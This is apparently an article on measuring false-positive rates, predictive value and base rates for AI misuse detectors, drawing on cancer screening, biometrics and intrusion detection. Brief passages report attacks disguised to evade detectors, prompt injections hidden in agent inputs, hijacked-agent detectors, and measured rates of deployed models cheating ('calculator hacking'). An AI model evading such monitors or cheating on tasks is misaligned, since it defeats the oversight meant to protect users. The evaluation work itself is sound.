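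*Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PATHFINDER 2, which gave the test once to people aged 50 or over in the United States and Canada who were not under investigation for suspected cancer. The study had no comparison group and followed 32,007 people for a year to see who was diagnosed with cancer.

NHS-Galleri was a randomized trial of a multi-cancer early detection test in 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England. Half had the test every year for three years, and the other half gave blood that the researchers stored. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each round of testing.

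| Study | Tests analysed | False-positive rate | Sensitivity, all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCGA validation | known patients and controls | 0.5% | 51.5% |
| PATHFINDER 2 | 32,007 | 0.36% | 39.3% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 1 | 70,325 | 0.44% | 37.2% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 2 | 64,498 | 0.40% | 27.1% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 3 | 62,323 | 0.50% | 26.7% |
| NHS-Galleri, all rounds | 197,146 | 0.45% | 30.7% |

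The false-positive rate hardly changed, but sensitivity fell from 51.5% to 30.7%, partly because the studies defined it differently. In CCGA, sensitivity was the share of people with a known cancer who tested positive. The two later studies report *episode sensitivity*, the share of people diagnosed within 12 months of the blood test who had tested positive. This measure counts a cancer that became detectable only after the test as a miss, which lowers the figure, but it leaves out cancers that nobody finds within the year, which raises it. Nabavizadeh and colleagues warn against comparing episode sensitivity directly with the case–control figure.

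Unlike NHS-Galleri, PATHFINDER 2 counts recurrences of old cancers as well as new ones. Without the recurrences, its sensitivity is about 151/395, or 38%, almost the same as the 37.2% in NHS-Galleri's first round. The further fall to 30.7% comes entirely from the second and third rounds. A first round finds cancers that have built up undetected over years, including many that are easy to detect. Later rounds mostly find newer cancers and those the test missed before. Neal and colleagues suggest that these may be less advanced or of types that are harder to detect. Differences in broad stage can explain little of the fall, since 57% of the cancers diagnosed in the first round and 59% in the second were at stage I or II.

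Spectrum bias probably explains much of the remaining gap between 51.5% and 38%, but the change of definition makes it impossible to say how much. In CCGA, sensitivity was 16.8% for stage I cancers, 40.4% for stage II, 77.0% for stage III and 90.1% for stage IV. The same test would therefore have an overall sensitivity of 56% if patients were spread equally across the stages, but 35% if 60% were at stage I, 20% at stage II and 10% at each of the others. Sensitivity also depends on the type of cancer. In NHS-Galleri, the test detected 89% of liver and bile duct cancers but 2.5% of melanomas. In PATHFINDER 2, leaving out breast and prostate cancer raises sensitivity from 39.3% to 54.9%.

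The false-positive rate is steady overall but differs greatly between groups. In NHS-Galleri it was 0.18% for people in their fifties and 0.76% for people in their seventies, and it was 0.35% for women and 0.55% for men. A study with mostly younger controls would therefore have reported a much lower rate. It is uncertain why the rate rises with age, but some of the false positives may have been real cancers not yet found. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 received a cancer diagnosis in the next two rounds, usually in an organ that the test had predicted.

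Good error rates also don't prove that screening helps. NHS-Galleri didn't meet its main goal of reducing stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 types of cancer. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives the ratio of the two groups' rates as 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.14. Stage IV diagnoses fell by 14%, but a larger increase at stage III outweighed this. GRAIL attributes the increase partly to earlier detection of cancers that would otherwise have reached stage IV. That may be right, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer people die. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the results concluded that the test isn't ready for population-wide screening.

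### Random strangers and look-alikes

In biometrics, the easy negatives are pairs of random strangers. Most of these pairs differ in sex, age or ancestry, and face recognition software seldom confuses them. A person who borrows a passport will choose one from someone who looks similar, so the false-match rate on random pairs can greatly understate how often a border gate would accept such a person.

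Suppose that 2% of random pairs share the same sex, age group and region of origin. The software wrongly matches 1 in 20,000 of these pairs and 1 in 10 million of the others. The overall false match rate is then

0.02 × 1/20,000 + 0.98 × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 1.1 in a million

The rate for similar pairs is 45 times as high. The overall rate is accurate for random strangers, but a tester who reports only that rate would greatly underestimate how often borrowed passports would be accepted.

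False match rates also differ among similar pairs. NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects tested 189 algorithms and found that these rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, the rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were usually higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for other age groups. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data cause part of the difference. Newer algorithms may have quite different rates, but gaps this large show why an average over all pairs isn't enough.

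Identical twins are the extreme case, since most algorithms match them to each other. If 1 person in 125 has an identical twin, a test of a million people contains at most 4,000 twin pairs among about 500 billion pairs. Even if the software matches every twin pair, this raises an overall false match rate of one in a million by less than 1%. But for someone trying to stop their identical twin from unlocking their phone, the false match rate is close to 100%.

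The same pattern appears in software that matches company names. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested five methods of deciding whether two names belong to the same corporate family. All five had a false-positive rate of 0.0% on random pairs of unrelated companies, but 1.0% to 6.5% on unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. The higher rates matter more in practice, because a working system first discards the obviously different pairs and compares only the rest.

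Anthropic's two-stage misuse detection system refuses roughly 0.9% of the exchanges that its first stage escalates (0.05% of traffic refused, out of 5.5% escalated). A developer who tested the second stage of such a system alone on ordinary text would probably measure a much lower rate. The right negatives for testing the second stage are harmless exchanges that the first stage has escalated.

### Ordinary prompts and security questions

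Kramár and colleagues report separate false-positive rates for ordinary coding prompts and for hard negatives, which here are harmless single questions and conversations about cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the questions, such as requests to check code for weaknesses. The conversations are synthetic and never become malicious, though they imitate attacks that develop over several turns. The table gives the rates for six of the 16 detectors in the main results.

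| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with instructions | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% |
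| Simple probe with running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% |

Twelve of the 16 detectors flagged under 1% of the ordinary prompts, but each of them flagged between 4.7% and 25.5% of the security questions. The detectors also ranked differently on the two sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the selected probe on ordinary prompts, but about twice as many on security questions. The comparison on security questions is uncertain because it probably rests on about 21 false alarms from Gemini and 10 from the probe.

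Kramár and colleagues accept occasional false alarms on hard negatives. Their overall error score weights the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives. They also set the thresholds using validation data that contained no hard negatives, so that step did nothing to limit false positives on them.

Stricter thresholds reduce the problem but don't remove it. One of the two probes mentioned earlier flagged 0.04% of ordinary prompts but 6.0% of the security questions, a rate about 150 times as high. The other flagged 0.05% of ordinary prompts and 2.0% of the security questions, about 40 times as high. At 2%, a security tester with 20 exchanges a day would see a false alarm every two or three days.

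Even the ordinary prompts cover only part of ordinary use. The test set contains only coding prompts, and the validation set contains only prompts on other subjects. This split is a sensible way to check whether a threshold still works on different traffic, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate on everyday chat. Prompt length can matter even more than subject. One probe flagged 1.1% of the short coding prompts and 82% of the very long ones, which the researchers made by adding whole collections of code to coding prompts.

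### Medical, legal and security questions

Lee and colleagues also tested their detector on harmless questions from three professional fields. The detector's results depend on which model it protects, because it uses that model's word probabilities.

| Protected model | Security (750 questions) | Medical (1,000) | Legal (1,063) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
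| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 8.8% | 13.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.1% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

Medical questions caused the most false alarms for five of the six models, and security questions caused the most for the sixth. A developer therefore can't guess which field will be worst, or assume that a field is safe because another model had no trouble with it. Finding no false alarms in 750 questions puts an upper bound of 0.4% on the false-positive rate, which is useful but far too high to support a claim of 0.05%.

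On general prompts, the detector flagged 105 of 4,500 (2.3%) across three of these models, Llama-3, Qwen2 and Mistral. Its false-positive rate on the same three models averaged 10.1% for medical questions, 6.3% for security questions and 2.8% for legal ones. But 82 of the 105 false alarms came from one collection of general instructions on Mistral. The detector flagged only one of those 82 prompts when it protected Llama-3 and none when it protected Gemma. Whether a harmless example is hard to classify therefore depends on the detector as well as the text. Testing on a collection of one detector's past mistakes will make that detector look worse than a competitor, even if the competitor makes just as many mistakes on other prompts.

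Other test sets contain harmless examples that are easier than those in real use. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tested a scanner that looks for malicious code in add-ons for AI agents. The scanner raised no false alarms on 270 harmless add-ons, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 1.4% for the false-positive rate. However, the researchers had generated these add-ons to contain no malicious behaviour. Real add-ons often run other programs and connect to the internet for legitimate reasons, and the paper acknowledges that they would be a harder test. The interval accounts for the limited number of add-ons tested, but not for how easy they were.

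### Holding out whole datasets

Most developers split each dataset at random into training and test sets, so both sets share the same sources, style and formatting. If the harmful prompts come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, a detector can score well by learning to tell the collections apart.

*When Benchmarks Lie* measures this effect with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The researchers trained a probe on 17 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Ordinary random splits inflated the AUROC by 8.4 percentage points compared with this method. The difference in accuracy ranged from 1% to 25% depending on the dataset. The researchers also found that 28% of the text features most important to the probe were shortcuts that worked only for particular combinations of datasets.

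These results are for AUROC and accuracy, so they don't show how much a false-positive rate of 0.05% would change. It could change a lot, because a modest shift in scores can multiply a small rate several times. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is set for 0.05%, a shift of half a standard deviation towards the threshold raises the rate to about 0.26%. In the running example, that would mean 26,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000.

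Holding out datasets tests a detector on unfamiliar text, but it can't show that the detector will work on all such text. Suppose a detector stays within its false-positive limit on each of 18 harmless datasets, held out in turn. If those datasets are a random sample of possible sources, the detector could still exceed the limit on up to 15% of other sources, by the same calculation as the rule of 3. Public datasets are hardly a random sample of the ways people use a language model, so even this bound is optimistic.

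### The average and the worst group

A developer should report both the traffic-weighted false-positive rate and the rate in the worst group. The weighted rate predicts the total number of false alarms, and therefore the amount of review work. The worst group's rate shows how often the detector flags harmless use by the most affected users.

To calculate the weighted rate, the developer sorts a random sample of traffic by topic to get each topic's share, w_g, and then measures the false-positive rate in each topic. For a detector that flags 0.05% of ordinary exchanges and 2% of harmless security questions, the next table shows how the result changes with the share of security questions in the running example's 10 million exchanges a day.

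| Share of security questions | Traffic-weighted rate | False alarms a day | Share of false alarms from security questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.052% | 5,200 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.070% | 6,950 | 29% |
| 5% | 0.148% | 14,750 | 68% |
| 20% | 0.440% | 44,000 | 91% |

A general chatbot might be near the top of the table, and a programming tool popular with security firms near the bottom. The worst group's rate is 2% in every row.

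Nobody knows what share of real traffic resembles a set of hard negatives. The results on Kramár and colleagues' security questions therefore show that their detectors have a problem with such requests, but not how many false alarms a day would result. Averaging the false-positive rates on ordinary prompts and hard negatives with equal weight would be worse than reporting neither, because it would imply that half of all traffic concerns security.

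A random sample contains few examples of rare topics. If Google's 33,132 short prompts were a random sample of all traffic, a topic with a 1% share would have about 331 of them. Even if none of those caused a false alarm, the upper bound on the topic's false-positive rate would be 0.9%, a hundred times the bound for the whole set. The developer therefore has to sample rare topics more heavily, then weight the results by each topic's share of traffic.

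How heavily depends on the goal. The variance of the weighted rate is

Var(f) = Σ w_g² × f_g(1 − f_g)/n_g

where n_g is the number of negatives tested in group g. The most precise estimate comes from making n_g proportional to w_g × √(f_g(1 − f_g)). When security questions make up 1% of traffic in the example, they should then make up about 6% of the test set. Out of 60,000 negatives, that is about 3,600 security questions instead of the 600 in a simple random sample.

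Setting a limit for every group requires far more examples. To claim that the false-positive rate is at most 0.05% in each of ten topics, a developer needs at least 6,000 harmless examples per topic, or 60,000 in all, with no false alarms. The claim needs no correction for testing ten topics, because the detector must pass all ten tests, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing in any topic where its rate is above the limit. But a good detector can easily fail. If its true rate is 0.01% in every topic, it has a 55% chance of passing each test and a 0.2% chance of passing all ten. Using 21,100 examples per topic, or 211,000 in all, and allowing up to five false alarms in each topic raises its chance of passing all ten to about 81%.

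Picking out the worst group also exaggerates its rate. If 20 topics each have 1,000 harmless examples and a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, they will average one false alarm each. But there is an 81% chance that at least one topic will have three or more, a measured rate of at least 0.3%. Before reporting a topic as the worst, the developer should test it again on new examples.

### Attackers who adapt

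It is even harder to collect positives that resemble real use, because the people who produce them are trying to avoid detection. The selected probe in the Gemini study missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks, 2.4% of attacks disguised by publicly known methods, and 42% of attacks disguised by a language model. All three figures are for the same threshold, so an average would depend mostly on how many attacks of each kind the researchers included. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports a similar gap for three existing kinds of detector, which caught only 7% to 37% of attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads.

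Lee and colleagues' detector caught all 50 harmful prompts in a standard attack, but only 24 of 50 when the attacker had full knowledge of how it worked. Four other detectors did worse under attacks aimed at them, catching between 0% and 22%. The researchers then added examples of a different attack that had evaded their detector. Its sensitivity to new examples of that attack rose from 42% to 93.5% when the attacker did not adapt to the change, while false positives rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When an attacker did adapt, the improved version caught 48%, compared with 24% for the original version in the same experiment.

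Biometric testers measure deliberate attacks separately from chance errors. The false match rate covers people who present their own face or finger without trying to imitate anyone else. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers people who use a fake to deceive the sensor, and it requires testers to report an error rate for each type of fake. An average across types would mislead, because an attacker can choose whichever type works best.

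A successful attack on a misuse detector is a false negative because the attacker wants to avoid a flag, whereas in biometrics the attacker usually wants a match, so a successful attack is a false positive. Evaluations of misuse detectors therefore need to report sensitivity separately for each kind of attack, along with the number of attempts and how much the attackers knew about the detector. Sensitivity to an untried attack could be anywhere from zero to 100%, however many examples of other attacks were tested.

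## What a flag means when misuse is rare

The probability that a flagged exchange is real misuse is called the *positive predictive value*. It depends on the detector's sensitivity, its false-positive rate, and the *prevalence* of misuse, which is the share of all exchanges that are misuse. A company therefore can't calculate it from the detector's error rates alone, even if it has measured them correctly.

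In the running example, 80 of 5,080 flags are real, or 1.6%. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the same calculation is

positive predictive value = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

It is often easier to work in odds, here the number of real flags for each false one:

odds that a flag is real = π/(1 − π) × s/f

The factor π/(1 − π) gives the odds of misuse before the detector runs, which are 1 to 99,999 in the example. The factor s/f is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely the detector is to flag misuse than a harmless exchange. Here it is 0.8/0.0005 = 1,600. This is high, but it raises the odds only to 1,600 to 99,999, or about 1 to 62.5.

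For half of the flags to be real, the likelihood ratio must be 99,999. At a sensitivity of 80%, that requires the false-positive rate to fall to 0.0008%. Raising sensitivity alone would not be enough, because even if the detector caught all 100 attempts, only 2.0% of its flags would be real at the old false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
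|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.05% | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.0008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

The table is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually lowers sensitivity along with the false-positive rate. If sensitivity fell to 40%, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.0004% for half of the flags to be correct.

By the rule of 30, confirming a false-positive rate of 0.0008% takes about 3.75 million benign exchanges. The service in the example handles that many exchanges in nine hours, and the detector would flag about 60 of them, half of which would be actual misuse. Reviewers would need to check only those 60. An outside evaluator lacks this traffic and would have to collect the 3.75 million examples.

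### The same arithmetic in cancer screening

The Galleri blood test does much better on this measure. LabMedica reports that 937 of the 1,801 positive results in the English trial, or 52.0%, were confirmed as cancer.

Yet Galleri's likelihood ratio is only 0.307/0.0045, or about 68, compared with 1,600 for the imaginary misuse detector. A larger share of Galleri's flags are real because cancer was far more common in the trial than misuse is assumed to be. The trial's figures imply that about 1.5% of the tests were on people whom doctors diagnosed with cancer within the year, which is 1,500 times the assumed prevalence of misuse. If a misuse detector had Galleri's sensitivity and false-positive rate, the example service would get 31 real flags a day and 45,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be real.

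The predictive value also fell during the trial, from 58.0% in the first round of testing, mainly because the test later caught a smaller share of the cancers. The false-positive rate in the first round was almost the same as in the trial as a whole.

### Precision on a test set that is half misuse

Papers on AI usually call the positive predictive value *precision*. Many of them measure it on a test set in which about half of the examples are misuse. The result is a poor estimate of precision in deployment, where misuse is rare. The next table shows this for two detectors with a sensitivity of 80%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is sensitivity.

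| | False-positive rate 0.05% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, half misuse | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| F1, half misuse | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Precision, 1 in 100,000 misuse | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| F1, 1 in 100,000 misuse | 3.1% | 0.16% |

Multiplying the number of false alarms by twenty lowers F1 by half a percentage point on the balanced test set but divides it by about twenty in deployment.

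To recompute precision for a different prevalence, one multiplies the odds that a flag is real by the ratio of the new odds of misuse to the old. A precision of 99% on a balanced test set means odds of 99 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, those odds are 99,999 times lower, so about 0.1% of flags are real. The method needs precise figures, because a reported precision of 100% could be rounded from 99.5%, which gives 0.2% at this prevalence, or from anything higher. F1 alone is not enough to calculate precision, but if sensitivity R is also reported, precision is F1 × R/(2R − F1).

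Reporting the two error rates separately avoids the problem. Half of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues is misbehaviour, but they report a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. Neither rate depends on that proportion, so anyone can apply them to any prevalence.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of systems that detect when an AI agent has been hijacked or is behaving abnormally. In the test sets that included both normal and positive examples, the positives (attacks or anomalies) made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also tested several detectors itself. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision, recalculated for a 2% attack rate, was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for each correct one. That implies a likelihood ratio of only about 4, so at an attack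 rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%.

Recalculation assumes that deployment changes only the proportion of misuse, not the kinds of misuse and harmless text. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and found that changing only the share of hard negatives (harmless text that is easily mistaken for misuse) moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The false-positive rate in the formula must therefore be weighted by the mix of harmless text in deployment traffic.

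The choice of prevalence matters even more. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognize that another model is about to do something unethical, recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8%. Its targets are a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%, and none of the models tested met both. If a monitor just reached 70% precision at that prevalence, only about one in 3,700 of its flags would be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000.

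### Uncertainty about prevalence

Few companies know how common misuse is. For the detector in the running example, the predictive value would be 0.16% if 1 in a million exchanges were misuse, and 13.8% if 1 in 10,000 were. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate matters much less. If the 0.05% comes from 30 false alarms in 60,000 negatives, its 90% interval is roughly 0.035% to 0.065%, which gives a predictive value between 1.2% and 2.2% at the example's original misuse rate.

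Because the odds that a flag is correct are a product, independent uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale. A company that knows prevalence to within a factor of three and the false-positive rate to within 30% knows the odds to within a factor of about 3.1. Measuring the false-positive rate perfectly would only reduce that factor to three.

A small test set can leave the false-positive rate too uncertain to show how often flags are correct. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that flags harmful text in six categories. In three of them, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases. A false-positive rate of zero would make every flag correct, but the data are also consistent with a rate of 3.2%. At that rate and a prevalence of 1%, only one flag in five would be correct. In the other three categories, the observed false-positive rates imply that 18% to 36% of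 flags would be correct at the same prevalence. The harmless cases were written to resemble harmful ones, so the share of correct flags would probably be higher in ordinary traffic.

Prevalence is also hard to predict. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. The forecasts concern the models' answers rather than users' attempts at misuse, but the rates are similarly low. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate measured later. The worst, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 per 100,000, while the measured rate was 35.2. For a detector with a likelihood ratio of 1,600, about 2.6% of flags would be real at the forecast rate and 36% at the measured rate. The rates also changed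 during a single model's deployment, often by more than they differed between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that change.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A company knows its flag rate exactly, and it might hope to calculate prevalence from that. The flag rate q contains real and false flags:

q = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

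π = (q − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen (1978) proposed this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

In the running example, q is 0.0508%, and the formula correctly returns 1 in 100,000. But this result depends on a difference of 0.0008 percentage points between q and f. If the company's test had measured f as 0.045%, the estimate would be 7 in 100,000, and if it had measured f as 0.051%, the estimate would be negative.

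When the false-positive rate f is measured on 60,000 negatives, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the true prevalence. Reducing the standard error to half the true prevalence would take about 31 million negatives. Using unlabelled traffic as the negatives doesn't help, because the measured f would then equal q, the fraction of all traffic flagged, and the estimated prevalence would be zero.

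*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) gives a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women and girls who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and had correctly given negative results to 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the separate study.

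The estimator also fails if s equals f, because the test is then uninformative and the formula divides by zero. It also assumes that the error rates, which usually come from another dataset, apply to the traffic in question. A negative estimate is a clear sign that they don't, or that the samples are too small, but a positive estimate can be wrong for the same reasons without any such sign.

The method works well for common kinds of misuse. If 1% of exchanges broke a rule against harassment, an uncertainty of 30% in f would move the estimated prevalence only between 0.98% and 1.02%. For rare misuse, reviewing a sample of flags is far better, because it replaces the subtraction with a multiplication:

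π = q × positive predictive value/s

If reviewers check 300 flags and find real misuse in five, the estimated prevalence is between about 0.3 and 2.4 per 100,000, assuming the detector's sensitivity is 80%.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of programs that monitor a network for intruders. The *base-rate fallacy* is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The paper's introductory example is a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

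He then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that writes a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records, so the prevalence of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the share falls to 58%. If he groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of the alarms are real.

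One security officer might just manage to investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson argued that the officer wouldn't, because so many false alarms teach people to ignore them all. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, not on experiments in intrusion detection. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device even if only half of its alarms were false.

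Several systems of the time had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required, though a few came close. Their makers had tested them on limited data, so he left open how well the results would hold elsewhere.

The arithmetic is undisputed and applies to misuse detectors with little change. The assumption that a person reviews each alarm separately is easier to challenge. Axelsson noted that his calculation depends on the unit of analysis, and that someone using a stolen password would probably leave traces in many more than ten records. A company can run a second test before anyone sees the flag, combine several flags on one account, or respond mildly to a weak flag.

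### Running a second test

*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI systems for testing computer security, explains why a second test can help so much. If a second detector checks only what the first flagged, and the two make independent errors, the combined sensitivity is the product of their sensitivities. Their false-positive rates and likelihood ratios multiply in the same way.

In the running example, a second detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would keep 72 of the 80 real flags and 50 of the 5,000 false ones. The predictive value would rise from 1.6% to 59%. Combined sensitivity would fall to 72%, and the combined false-positive rate would be 0.0005%, lower than the 0.0008% that looked hard to reach with one detector.

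But two language models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even when their instructions differ. *Agentic Security* represents this with a parameter ρ. In a simple version, the second detector repeats the first one's verdict on a share ρ of the flagged exchanges and classifies the rest independently.

| Share of verdicts repeated (ρ) | Real flags left | False flags left | Share of flags that are real |
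|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| 5% | 72 | 298 | 20% |
| 20% | 74 | 1,040 | 6.6% |
| 50% | 76 | 2,525 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

If the second detector repeats 5% of the first one's verdicts, it loses most of its benefit, because false flags are so numerous that even a small share of them outnumbers the real ones. The survey recommends a second stage that differs substantially from the first, such as a model from another company, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. In one day, the first detector flags 5,000 harmless exchanges on the example service, more than the 3,000 that the rule of 30 requires to confirm the second detector's 1% false-positive rate.

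Some two-stage systems are designed to save computation instead. In the one Kramár and colleagues studied, a probe scores everything and a language model classifies only the cases that score between two thresholds. The probe alone flags cases above the upper threshold, so the multiplication doesn't apply to those flags.

The workload of the second stage depends on how much the first one flags. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that look for malicious instructions in the material an AI agent receives from its tools. If 1% of these tool outputs contain an attack, a standard probe at its default threshold sends 315,000 of every million to a second check. A probe trained with more closely matched harmless examples sends 74,000. At one second per check, the second stage would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the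 other. Since only 10,000 of the million outputs contain attacks, at most 14% of the 74,000 can be real.

### Pooling evidence from one account

An account that attempts misuse repeatedly should collect several flags, while most harmless accounts collect none. If the flags are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the account is attempting misuse.

Suppose the example service has 500,000 users who send 20 exchanges a day, and the day's 100 attempts come from 20 accounts with five attempts each. The table shows how many accounts have at least one, two, and three flags. It compares independent false flags with the clustered pattern used earlier, in which 5% of users have a false-positive rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero.

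| Flags in a day | Misusing accounts | Harmless accounts, independent | Share real, independent | Harmless accounts, clustered | Share real, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 20 | 4,976 | 0.4% | 4,552 | 0.4% |
| 2 or more | 20 | 24 | 46% | 421 | 4.5% |
| 3 or more | 19 | 0.07 | 99.6% | 25 | 43% |

If false flags were independent, three flags in a day would be nearly conclusive evidence of misuse. With clustering, only 43% of the accounts with three flags are misusing the system. That is still far better than 1.6%, and a reviewer would have only 44 accounts to check.

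Pooling does not help catch people who try only once. If the 100 attempts came from 100 different accounts, a rule that requires two flags would miss almost all of them, and an attacker who knows the rule can evade it by opening new accounts.

A more formal approach is to update the evidence after every step of a conversation and raise an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. The monitor that exceeded its guaranteed limit in the tests by Schirmer and colleagues works this way. It must estimate a separate distribution of scores for each step, which takes more data than setting one threshold.

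### Cheap responses to weak flags

A predictive value of 1.6% is too low for some responses and ample for others. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

positive predictive value × benefit > (1 − positive predictive value) × cost

where the benefit is that of acting on a real case and the cost is that of acting on a harmless one. With 62.5 false flags for each real one, the benefit has to be more than 62.5 times the cost. An automatic second check easily meets this condition, since 5,080 checks of one second each take 85 minutes of computing a day. Refusing an answer might meet it if the misuse could kill many people, but probably not if the worst outcome is a rude poem.

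At the other extreme, a company that accepts one wrongful ban for every nine justified ones could ban on a single flag only if flags were right 90% of the time. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 and a sensitivity of 80%, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.00009%. A company would need tens of millions of harmless exchanges to show that its detector achieves this rate, so a ban has to rest on more than one flag.

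### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

The rarity of misuse can affect the judgement of the person who reviews a flag. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) traces it to a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. Reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%.

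Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

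In normal clinical work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In the session, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists' decisions in the session could not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic, but the opposite happened. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 15 missed cancers, but its direction agrees with the laboratory work.

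*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, raising their threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. There was no reliable change in how well they could distinguish targets from other things. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in threshold, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

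In most of the low-prevalence conditions in those studies, 2% to 5% of cases contained a target. The effect may be stronger at lower rates. In a game that imitates airport screening, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

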